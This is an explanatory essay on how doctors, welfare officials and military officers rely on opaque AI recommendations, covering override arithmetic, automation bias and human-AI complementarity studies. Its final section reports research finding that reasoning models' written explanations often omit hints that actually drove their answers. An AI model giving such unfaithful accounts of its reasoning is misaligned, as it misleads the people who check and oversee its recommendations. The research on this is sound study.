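# Relying on AI whose reasoning cannot be checked: decisions in medicine, government and defence

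## What it means that a machine's reasoning cannot be checked

An opaque system is a machine whose output people can read but who cannot follow or verify how it actually reached that output. Most current AI is opaque because it consists of neural networks, which are programs that adjust millions or billions of internal numbers to fit examples. Older software followed rules that a programmer wrote down. Doctors, welfare officials and military commanders increasingly receive recommendations from opaque systems. A recommendation is an output that a person or office must accept, change or reject before anyone acts on it. Reliance means acting on a recommendation, and trust is the attitude behind that reliance. To override a recommendation is to change or reject it.

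For example, in German breast screening, a radiologist may look at four X-ray images of a woman's breasts and see nothing suspicious. The software may then show an alert that marks a region of the image and prompts the radiologist to reconsider, but it does not explain why it marked that region. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, counted 2,233 such alerts among 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the software. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of those led to a cancer diagnosis.

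Recommendations in government and defence work in the same way. A welfare office's software might compare each claim for housing benefit with past claims and mark one as probable fraud. A caseworker then has to pay, refuse or investigate the claim. An intelligence unit's software might combine satellite images, intercepted phone signals and drone video, and list a building as a suspected enemy command post. An officer then has to decide whether the building goes forward as a target.

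### Checking the answer and checking the reasoning

A person can sometimes test a conclusion without knowing how anyone reached it. The clearest example is in arithmetic. A computer may take months to find the prime factors of a very large number, but anyone can multiply the factors together and see whether they give the original number. The marked scan is nearly as clear a case. A biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for a pathologist to examine, determines whether the region was cancerous, whatever pattern in the image set off the alert. The biopsy result is the ground truth, the fact that shows whether the recommendation was right.

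*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a similar check in security work. An opaque system flags someone as a threat, and a human reviews the video and sees no weapon. The reviewer stops the mistake, although nobody knows what caused it. This works because the reviewer can check the flag directly against the video, and because the software cannot act on its own, which leaves time to look.

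Often one of those conditions is missing. Bank records can show that a benefit claimant had undeclared income, but not that the claimant intended to deceive, which fraud usually requires. Drone video can show vehicles outside a building without showing who is inside. If the officer checks the building against the same phone intercepts that the software used, the check adds no new evidence. Forecasts are even harder to check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, and counts "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty no system can remove. There may be nothing definite to compare long written outputs against, because they often have no single correct answer, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

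People also easily forget the cases that a machine does not flag. In the German study, the software tagged 154,891 of the AI-supported examinations as normal. Radiologists read them anyway, sent 8,032 to further review, and found 20 cancers. A fraud office that opens only the flagged files has no such check, so it cannot learn what its software misses.

A decision can be unlawful even when the system's answer is correct. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) describes a hypothetical targeting system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but never takes account of civilians nearby. Every identification would pass a check, but some of the strikes could still be unlawful, because the law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. Likewise, a fraud flag may be correct but rest on the claimant's nationality, a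 basis that discrimination law may forbid. In such cases, somebody needs to check the grounds for the answer. When nobody can check either the grounds or the answer in time, the only evidence left is the system's past record, which shows how the system performs in general and is only indirect evidence about the current case.

### Where the opacity comes from

The usual philosophical definition of opacity comes from work on computer simulation in science. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process at that time. In a mathematical proof, for instance, the relevant elements are the steps that help to justify the theorem. A process is *essentially* opaque to an agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know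 all the relevant elements.

Under this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a moment, as *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) stresses, so the same fraud model can be opaque to different degrees for the claimant, the caseworker and the engineer who built it. The definition is also strict, since one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. By that standard, a laboratory analyser is opaque to most of its users, and Humphreys himself notes the old question of whether users must know how an instrument works to know that its display is accurate. Opacity alone therefore cannot settle whether it is reasonable to rely on a machine.

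Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) summarised the article.

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle to checking a machine's reasoning. A company may conceal its method because the method is valuable, or an agency may do so to stop people from gaming their scores. People created this obstacle and can remove it by changing secrecy laws or giving independent auditors access.

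Even if every line of a machine's code were public, most officials and most of the people affected by its decisions would lack the technical knowledge to read it. Education helps, and so do specialists who can explain the code.

Of the obstacles to checking a machine's reasoning, the scale of learned models is the hardest to remove. *Philosophical Disquisitions* describes a mismatch between how people and algorithms make sense of the world: a program that has adjusted itself to billions of examples may produce useful results by a logic that no human can interpret. The difficulty is that a finished network contains too many numbers for a person to survey, not that the training method is obscure. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes that students in a first course often write the training procedure themselves, and that anyone with access can look up each number.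 Even designers with full access to the learning process might not understand it, according to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026). Wood and Rebera add that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, replacing it before anyone has finished reviewing the old version.

The three sources can occur together. A welfare agency may have signed a contract that keeps the vendor's model confidential, employ caseworkers who could not read it, and use a network that no expert could fully trace. A court that orders disclosure removes only the first of these obstacles.

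### The objection that human experts are opaque too

Nobody can trace how a senior radiologist comes to feel that a shadow looks wrong. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, concluded from such cases that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. The Oxford ethicist Zohny writes in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* that clinicians rely on tacit expertise and mental shortcuts that they struggle to explain even to themselves. Petter Johansson's "choice blindness" experiments give the point some support. People picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and sincerely explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

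It is hard to dispute that human reasoning is hidden too, but a patient who relies on a doctor relies on more than what happens in the doctor's head. The doctor has spent years practising under supervision and holds a licence that a regulator can take away. Colleagues can also question her, and the reasons she gives have consequences even when they are partly invented. In follow-up experiments, people who had defended a face they had not actually chosen went on choosing it later, because giving a reason had committed them to that choice. A doctor who justifies a decision one way on Monday and ignores that reason on Tuesday can expect a colleague to notice. A machine-written explanation may misstate the real basis of an answer, and the system has no professional duty to stand by it next time.

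Some of this support can be built around machines. The German screening software, for example, had a European certificate as a medical device. Other parts are harder to copy, above all the long shared experience of how human judgment goes wrong. This is Hill's main reply to Zerilli and colleagues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He argues that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, whereas AI systems change quickly, are built from many different datasets and may fail in ways no human would. A biased model may discriminate in new, hidden ways that are harder to predict than a biased official's.

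Hill's uniformity can hold even though doctors make different mistakes, which is a familiar reason for asking a second one. People share limits on how wrong they are likely to be, but their mistakes vary within those limits, so one person can catch another's.

That variation has a measurable value. Suppose *n* judges have errors of equal variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

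σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to three language models from different companies and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research had found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Averaging three judges removes about 53% of the error variance when the correlation is 0.2, but about 15% when it is 0.77, so the three models were worth roughly 1.2 independent ones.

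Spiro's models date from 2024, and more accurate successors will not necessarily err more independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and more accurate models had more correlated errors. The researchers also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently at random. Neither study tested cancer-detection or targeting software, so the exact numbers do not carry over to those systems, but the risk of shared errors does. That risk is extreme when an agency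 runs one model in all its offices, because a claimant who applies again at another office meets the same error.

Human experts cannot account for every internal step of their reasoning, so it is unreasonable to demand this of machines. Relying on a machine may still carry different risks from relying on an expert.

### How the three settings decided before AI

**Medicine.** A doctor took a history, examined the patient and drew up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, with the likely and the dangerous ones near the top. The doctor then used tests to rule conditions out. If doubt remained, the doctor asked a colleague or the patient sought a second opinion. In breast screening, a second opinion was standard. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and if either was suspicious, they met with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. Each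 stage, from the first reading to biopsy, was slower and more certain than the one before. Among the 201,079 women in the German study whose scans were read without the software, about 109 in every 1,000 went to a conference, 38 came back for more tests, 10 were advised to have a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

**Government.** An official opened a file, gathered documents, and applied a published rule to the facts. The claimant could supply missing evidence. The decision came in writing with reasons, and a claimant who disagreed could ask for a review and then go to a tribunal or court. According to a contribution to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, a refusal would normally also give a contact and explain how to reapply. The same contribution argues for keeping this standard when software helps to decide, because the agency then stays fully responsible and has to answer questions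 in ordinary language. The file mattered as much as the written decision, because a judge who had never met the official could use it to reconstruct what the official had known and which rule had decided the case.

**Armed forces.** A commander's staff prepared an estimate, a structured comparison of the enemy's possible actions, the commander's own options and the drawbacks of each. For a proposed target, intelligence officers assembled the evidence that a building had a military use. A legal adviser considered whether it was a lawful objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The commander then approved or refused the strike and was accountable for the decision, though riskier strikes commonly needed approval from a higher rank. No commander could retrace every analyst's reasoning, but he could ask what evidence supported a claim and how old it was. These checks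 sometimes failed. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts wrongly located a Yugoslav arms agency there, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address.

Speed makes it harder to work through this chain of questions. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

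The settings also differ in how much anyone can learn afterwards about whether a decision was right. Even in breast cancer screening, the correct diagnosis becomes known sooner for some patients than for others. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016 in which the screening programme detected only about 70% of cancers despite double reading. After a military strike, the attacker may be unable to visit the site to examine the evidence. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, has made strikes more accurate or less harmful, both of which its supporters claim.

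| | Clinical diagnosis | Government decisions about individuals | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time available** | Often under two minutes for a screening scan; hours to weeks for a difficult diagnosis | Usually days to months | Weeks for a planned target; minutes or less for a fleeting one |
| **Number of decisions** | Very many in screening: 461,818 women at 12 German sites in about 20 months (Eisemann and colleagues) | Thousands to millions under a single rule | Few in a slow campaign; hundreds or more in an intense one |
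| **Does ground truth appear later?** | Often, through biopsy or the course of the illness; a missed cancer may take years to show | In part, and mainly for claims that someone investigates or appeals | Sometimes; the attacker may never reach the site |
| **Who can contest the outcome?** | The patient, usually before treatment, and any colleague | The claimant, usually after the decision, through review and appeal | Staff and legal advisers before the strike; the people in the building normally cannot |

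## How people weigh advice they cannot check

In medicine, government and the armed forces, the usual safeguard against a wrong AI recommendation is a person with the power to override it. That person does not need to understand the AI, but the safeguard works only if they are more likely to override a wrong recommendation than a right one. How much more likely they must be depends on how often the AI and the person are each right.

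### When overriding the machine adds accuracy

Suppose that every case has two possible answers, such as cancer or no cancer. The machine gives the right answer with probability *a*, and the person, working alone, gives it with probability *c*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong in the cases where the machine is wrong. If the two agree, the person has no reason to override. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

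- The machine is wrong and the person is right, with probability (1 − *a*)*c*.
- The machine is right and the person is wrong, with probability *a*(1 − *c*).

Let *p* be the share of machine errors that the person overrides, and *q* the share of correct advice that the person overrides, both counted among disagreements. Overriding a machine error gains a correct answer, and overriding correct advice loses one. Review therefore beats always following the machine only if

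*p*(1 − *a*)*c* > *q* *a*(1 − *c*),

which rearranges to

*p*/*q* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] / [*c*/(1 − *c*)].

The left side is the override ratio. The right side is the machine's odds of being right divided by the person's odds. Here are 1,000 cases reviewed by a person who is right 80% of the time:

| | Machine right 90% of the time | Machine right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 776 |
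| Only the person right | 80 | 24 |
| Only the machine right | 180 | 194 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 6 |
| Override ratio needed | 2.25 | about 8.1 |

A hypothetical reviewer overrides 90% of the machine's errors and 30% of its correct advice, a ratio of 3. With the weaker machine, she corrects 72 errors and makes 54 right answers wrong, so the pair gets 918 cases right, compared with 900 for the machine alone. With the stronger machine, she corrects about 22 errors and makes about 58 right answers wrong, so the pair gets about 933 right, compared with 970 for the machine alone. Her judgment is as good as before and the pair gets more cases right than it used to, but her review now removes about 37 correct answers instead of adding 18.

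Review gets harder as the machine improves, because the weaker machine is right in 69% of disagreements and the stronger one in 89%. With the stronger machine, even a reviewer who catches all 24 errors she could catch must wrongly override fewer than 24 of the 194 correct recommendations, or about 12%, to do better than accepting every recommendation. She also sees few errors to learn from.

This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but they seldom are. A commander may think it far worse to strike a misidentified house than to hold back from a valid target. If correcting an error does five times as much good as overturning a right answer does harm, the ratio needed with the stronger machine falls from 8.1 to about 1.6. The lower ratio is enough only where overrides mostly prevent the worse kind of error. It is not enough for a reviewer who also approves strikes that the machine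 advised against.

When the person is a better judge than the machine, her decisions with its advice should be compared with her own record without it, because the organisation could ignore the machine. She improves on that record only if she accepts the machine's right advice often enough compared with its wrong advice. If she is right 90% of the time and the machine 80%, she must accept right advice at more than 2.25 times the rate at which she accepts wrong advice.

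### When people and machines make the same mistakes

When stated in counts, the condition does not require errors to be independent. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Suppose the machine is more accurate than the person, and the person never changes an answer on which both agree. Then the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if the machine errors the person corrects outnumber the correct recommendations the person rejects.

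Correlated errors make this harder. In the earlier example, the machine is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, so over 1,000 cases the machine makes 100 errors and the person makes 200. If the errors are independent, they coincide in 20 cases. If they coincide in 60, only the person is right in 40 cases and only the machine is right in 140, so the ratio needed rises from 2.25 to 3.5. Perfect review could then correct at most 40 of the machine's errors, down from 80. Even if the two never erred on the same case, the ratio needed would be 2.

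Evidence suggests that people and machines find the same cases hard. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They looked at cases where one unaided person disagreed with the machine, and asked what a second unaided person would have answered. The second person sided with the machine in 71% of the cases where it was right, but against it in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong, so a second independent opinion was less reliable when the machine needed correcting.

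Advice can also make human errors more like the model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors were more similar to the model's when they had its assistance than when they worked without it. An agency that measures its caseworkers' accuracy before installing the software may therefore overestimate how many of the software's errors they will catch.

### What reviewers achieve

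To measure an override ratio, a researcher needs to know the person's own answer, the machine's answer, the final decision and the correct answer for each case. Organisations rarely have all four. For example, a fraud office that rejects a flag and closes the file never learns whether the flag was correct. Campagner and colleagues had all four for seven clinical studies, in which doctors gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. The ratios below are calculated from their counts.

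| Task | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Doctors with machine | Override ratio achieved | Ratio needed to beat the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 1.45 | 2.08 |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 1.34 | 2.11 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 4.70 | 0.94 |
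| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 2.74 | 0.72 |

In the first four studies the machine was better than the doctors, and the doctors' overrides reduced accuracy. In the other three the doctors were at least as good as the machine, and the two together did better than either alone. The spinal result stands out, but it comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images. Researchers simulated the machine in five of the seven studies.

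In those four studies, doctors mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. Those who started with the right answer kept it against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, and those who started with the wrong answer kept it against right advice 59% to 84% of the time. Because the machine was more often right than they were, this led to more wrong answers than it prevented. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap" and propose that a strong machine makes people less willing to correct it, but their counts suggest that the cause was doctors' reluctance to change their answers.

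The ten datasets show the same stubbornness. When the machine disagreed with people, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right, a ratio of about 1.2. They needed a ratio of about 1.6 to match the machine's accuracy, because it correctly disagreed with them in 21% of all cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%.

Berger and colleagues separate two explanations with signal detection theory, a method for describing how well someone tells a signal from noise. People may be poor at telling right advice from wrong, or they may lean too far towards their own view whatever the advice. The usual measure of the first ability is

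*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a result of zero means that the person cannot tell the two apart. The pooled figures of 34% and 20% give a *d*′ of about 0.43, which is low.

A reviewer who is this poor at telling the machine's errors from its correct advice could still do less harm by overriding only when she feels sure. Under the standard version of the model, people with a *d*′ of 0.43 would roughly break even if they overrode about 39% of the machine's errors and 24% of its correct advice, far fewer overrides than they actually made. As the machine improves, the break-even point moves towards almost never overriding, and the purpose of the review becomes unclear.

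Bringing in a second person can work better than asking the first to reconsider. Berger and colleagues simulated an arrangement in which a person and a machine judge each case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the machine's advice, settles disagreements. This was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice-taking, because the benefit of the second person confirming the machine's right answers outweighed the harm of endorsing its wrong ones. It required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

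### Automation bias

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when one's own evidence or judgment should have led to a different decision. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on the use of language models in infectious disease consultations, cites Skitka and colleagues' explanation that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information or to consider everything they already have. It also cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

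Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a similar pattern in primary care, where experienced doctors resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did.

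These radiologists deferred to the AI, while the doctors in the seven clinical studies mostly resisted its advice. One likely reason is that the doctors in the clinical studies had already committed to an answer. The tasks also differed. A radiologist unsure which of several grades to assign has less reason to reject a suggestion than a doctor who has already decided that a bone is broken. Neither result supports a general claim that professionals trust AI too much or too little.

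#### The trial with AI-trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether wrong advice from a language model misleads physicians even after training. Between June and August 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference material. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

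Three assessors, who did not know each physician's group, scored each answer for its list of possible diagnoses, its use of evidence for and against them, and its next steps. The group with sound recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed ones 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups voluntarily consulted ChatGPT.

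The averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points.

The lower scores may simply reflect wrong information rather than a bias towards machines. A doctor given a wrong laboratory value would also diagnose less accurately. No group in the trial received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial cannot show that physicians deferred because the source was a machine. No group worked unaided either, so part of the gap may be help that the second group missed rather than harm from the errors. Dratsch's experiment has a similar weakness, since it did not compare a machine's wrong suggestions with a human's.

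Physicians who accept false AI recommendations may be deferring to machines in particular, or they may be responding normally to plausible falsehoods. The harm to a misdiagnosed patient is the same, but the remedy differs. In the first case, warnings about machines may help. In the second, physicians need a way to tell which recommendations are false, and a course on the general weaknesses of language models will not give them one.

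#### Telling doctors how accurate the advice is

A later trial gave some physicians information about the AI's accuracy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Both groups worked on six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard set of test questions, meant to set realistic expectations. The second was a rating of each recommendation's accuracy, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

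The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or large. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial cannot separate their effects, but the rating of each case is the more likely cause. A benchmark score is the same for every recommendation, so it can make a doctor more or less sceptical overall but cannot show her which recommendations to doubt. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) supports this reading. In its experiments every system was right 66% of the time, but people gained more from those whose stated confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

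The traffic light relies on three other opaque systems, so it can only warn of errors that those systems detect. The researchers planted clinically significant errors, which may have been easier for other models to detect than the errors a model makes on its own. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that the light would sometimes be green when it should be red. The trial shows that physicians can use good warnings, but a clinic would still need to measure how well its warnings catch the errors its own system makes.

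People do not always use better information. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful, with predictions from a model that was right 90% of the time. They were right only 76% of the time, even though they could see the model's accuracy and confidence. Copying the model would have made them right about 89% of the time. They were reluctant to accept the model's confident verdicts that someone was lying.

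### Learning from the machine's record

A reviewer who relies too much or too little on advice at first might correct this with experience, but experiments have found two opposite ways that correction can go wrong.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less often than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). Their participants forecast outcomes such as how well business school applicants would later perform. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw its mistakes. All then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

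Later work narrowed the claim. Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people often preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, so they do not have a general distaste for machines. In the deception experiment and the ten datasets, people neglected good advice, but this can happen without their having seen the advice fail, whereas Dietvorst's effect was specifically a reaction to visible error. His models were also simple statistical ones. These later results do not show how strongly doctors or officials react when they see a current AI system make a mistake.

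The second failure is to keep relying on a machine despite its record of being wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with a new drug for an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

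In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The drug's true effectiveness was therefore 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. Physicians rated it at 67.6 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others.

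Because the physicians followed the labels, they had too little evidence to see that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Judging whether a drug works requires comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and three untreated patients are too few. The physicians saw many treated patients recover and credited the drug. A fraud office that investigates only flagged claims has the same problem, because any fraud it finds seems to confirm the flags.

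The physicians' stated opinions of AI did not predict what they did. In the first experiment, those who rated the system as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than those who rated it less reliable. This fits wider evidence that how much people say they trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Drawing on 22 experimental studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust questionnaires do not show whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. A hospital that surveys its staff and finds them sceptical of AI therefore learns little about how they will respond to its recommendations.

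Vinas and colleagues urge caution about applying their results to clinics, where doctors know their patients' histories and can do more than give or withhold one drug. They gave the physicians no reason to suspect the system, and doctors might have watched the outcomes more closely if they had known it was experimental. The bias may not be specific to AI, because an earlier study by the same group, which did not present the labels as the work of an AI, found the same pattern in members of the public.

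The two failures are compatible if people notice errors they can see in a single case but miss those that appear only across many. Dietvorst's participants could see a forecast miss its target. Vinas's physicians could discover the error only by comparing recovery rates across four groups of patients, because no single case proved a label wrong. If this explanation is right, an organisation may drop a good system after one conspicuous mistake and keep a bad one whose errors show only in the statistics. Someone then has to compile those statistics, because people who use the system case by case are unlikely to notice the errors themselves.

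### The results across many experiments

For several years the main summary of this research was *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

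The average covers both gains and losses, as one would expect from the override formula. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

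The same group has since automated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find, read and code experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The earlier and newer analyses share hardly any studies, so this is close to an independent replication. However, the group checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they warn that experiments that test the AI alone may differ from the rest.

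Both analyses set a demanding standard, because an organisation can choose the better of the two only if it knows which is better, and it may not know that for a new kind of case. The experiments also provide little evidence about experienced professionals, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person review everything. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than others, although the researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested one such division for rating whether statements were factual. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and people 75.1%. People were then given only the cases in which the AI was least confident, about 15% of the total as estimated from the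 published accuracies. On those cases the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, and overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

Accuracy rose because the researchers had found the cases that people judged better than the AI, although the people were no more skilled than before. The gain of 1.6 points may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose a confidence threshold at which the combined accuracy was close to its highest. The method also fails when the AI is confident but wrong, because no person then sees the case. In the 2026 experiments reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, none of the methods tested could reliably identify the cases in which human judgment was better.

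## Whether the machine's explanations help

Many AI systems give an explanation with each recommendation. The explanation can describe how the system reached its answer, so that a doctor or official can reject a recommendation that rests on a bad reason. It can also argue for the recommendation by pointing to evidence they can check, even if that evidence isn't what led the system to its answer. For example, if software recommends a drug and cites a patient's high cholesterol, the doctor can confirm the cholesterol level from the laboratory report, but something else in the record may have produced the recommendation.

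### What each kind of explanation shows

The common kinds of explanation are confidence figures, heat maps, similar past cases and written reasoning. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared all four in a study of skin diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

Confidence figures come from the last step of the computation. A classifier, which is a program that sorts cases into categories, ends by computing a score *z* for each possible answer. It usually converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

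*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

A figure of 83% for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, shows how far the final scores favoured melanoma over the alternatives. It does not show what in the image raised or lowered those scores. It can be relied on as the chance that the answer is right only if someone checks that about 83% of the images given that figure really show melanoma, and checks again when the mix of patients changes.

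A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the answer. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, estimates how much the score for the chosen answer would change if the network's internal response to each region changed slightly. The map doesn't show what the network detected in those regions. If a patch over a mole is bright, the network could have responded to the mole's border, its colour or a hair lying across it.

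To find similar past cases, the software represents each image as a list of numbers computed inside the network and retrieves the stored images with the closest numbers. The user can see which images have similar numbers, but not which shared feature made them similar. Xu and colleagues retrieved only images with the same label as the prediction, so if the classifier misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, the user saw only real melanomas for comparison.

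In a technique called chain of thought, a language model writes out steps before answering. Those steps can affect the answer because the model generates it partly from them. A language model can also write a justification for an answer that already exists. In the skin study, an image classifier made each diagnosis and a separate model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanation. GPT-4V's explanations were arguments for the diagnoses, and even a sensible one did not record how the classifier had reached its diagnosis.

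### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined, though it can leave out unimportant details. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, because a fluent and medically correct paragraph may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

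Researchers usually cannot observe a model's whole reasoning process, so they change something in the question and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "the answer is C" to questions. The models usually chose the suggested answer, though they would often have answered differently without the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

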